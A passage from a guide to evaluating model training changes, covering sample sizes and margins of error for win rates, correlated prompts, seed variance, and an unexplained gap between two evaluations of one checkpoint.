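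**The evaluation has to be large enough for the size of the gain.** For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Comparisons per version | Margin for one win rate near 50% | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

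Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. These figures assume a different prompt for each comparison. If a team instead uses 400 prompts six times each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,400 comparisons give about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. The margin for one win rate is then 2.8 points.

More comparisons can't make up for having only one seed. If real differences between seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points, 2,400 comparisons on one run estimate the recipe's performance with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Splitting the same 2,400 comparisons across three seeds reduces the margin to 3.0 points.

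All versions also need the same evaluation script, prompts and sampling settings. Verma evaluated one checkpoint twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and he has not found the reason. If a repair had come between the two evaluations, the 7.7-point difference could have looked like its effect.

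A team that can't run all of these tests may still reasonably keep a change that helps. It should record the change as a workaround and mark the original fault as unresolved, with the failed checkpoint and its rollouts attached. If the same pattern appears in a later run, the team can resume the tests from that checkpoint.
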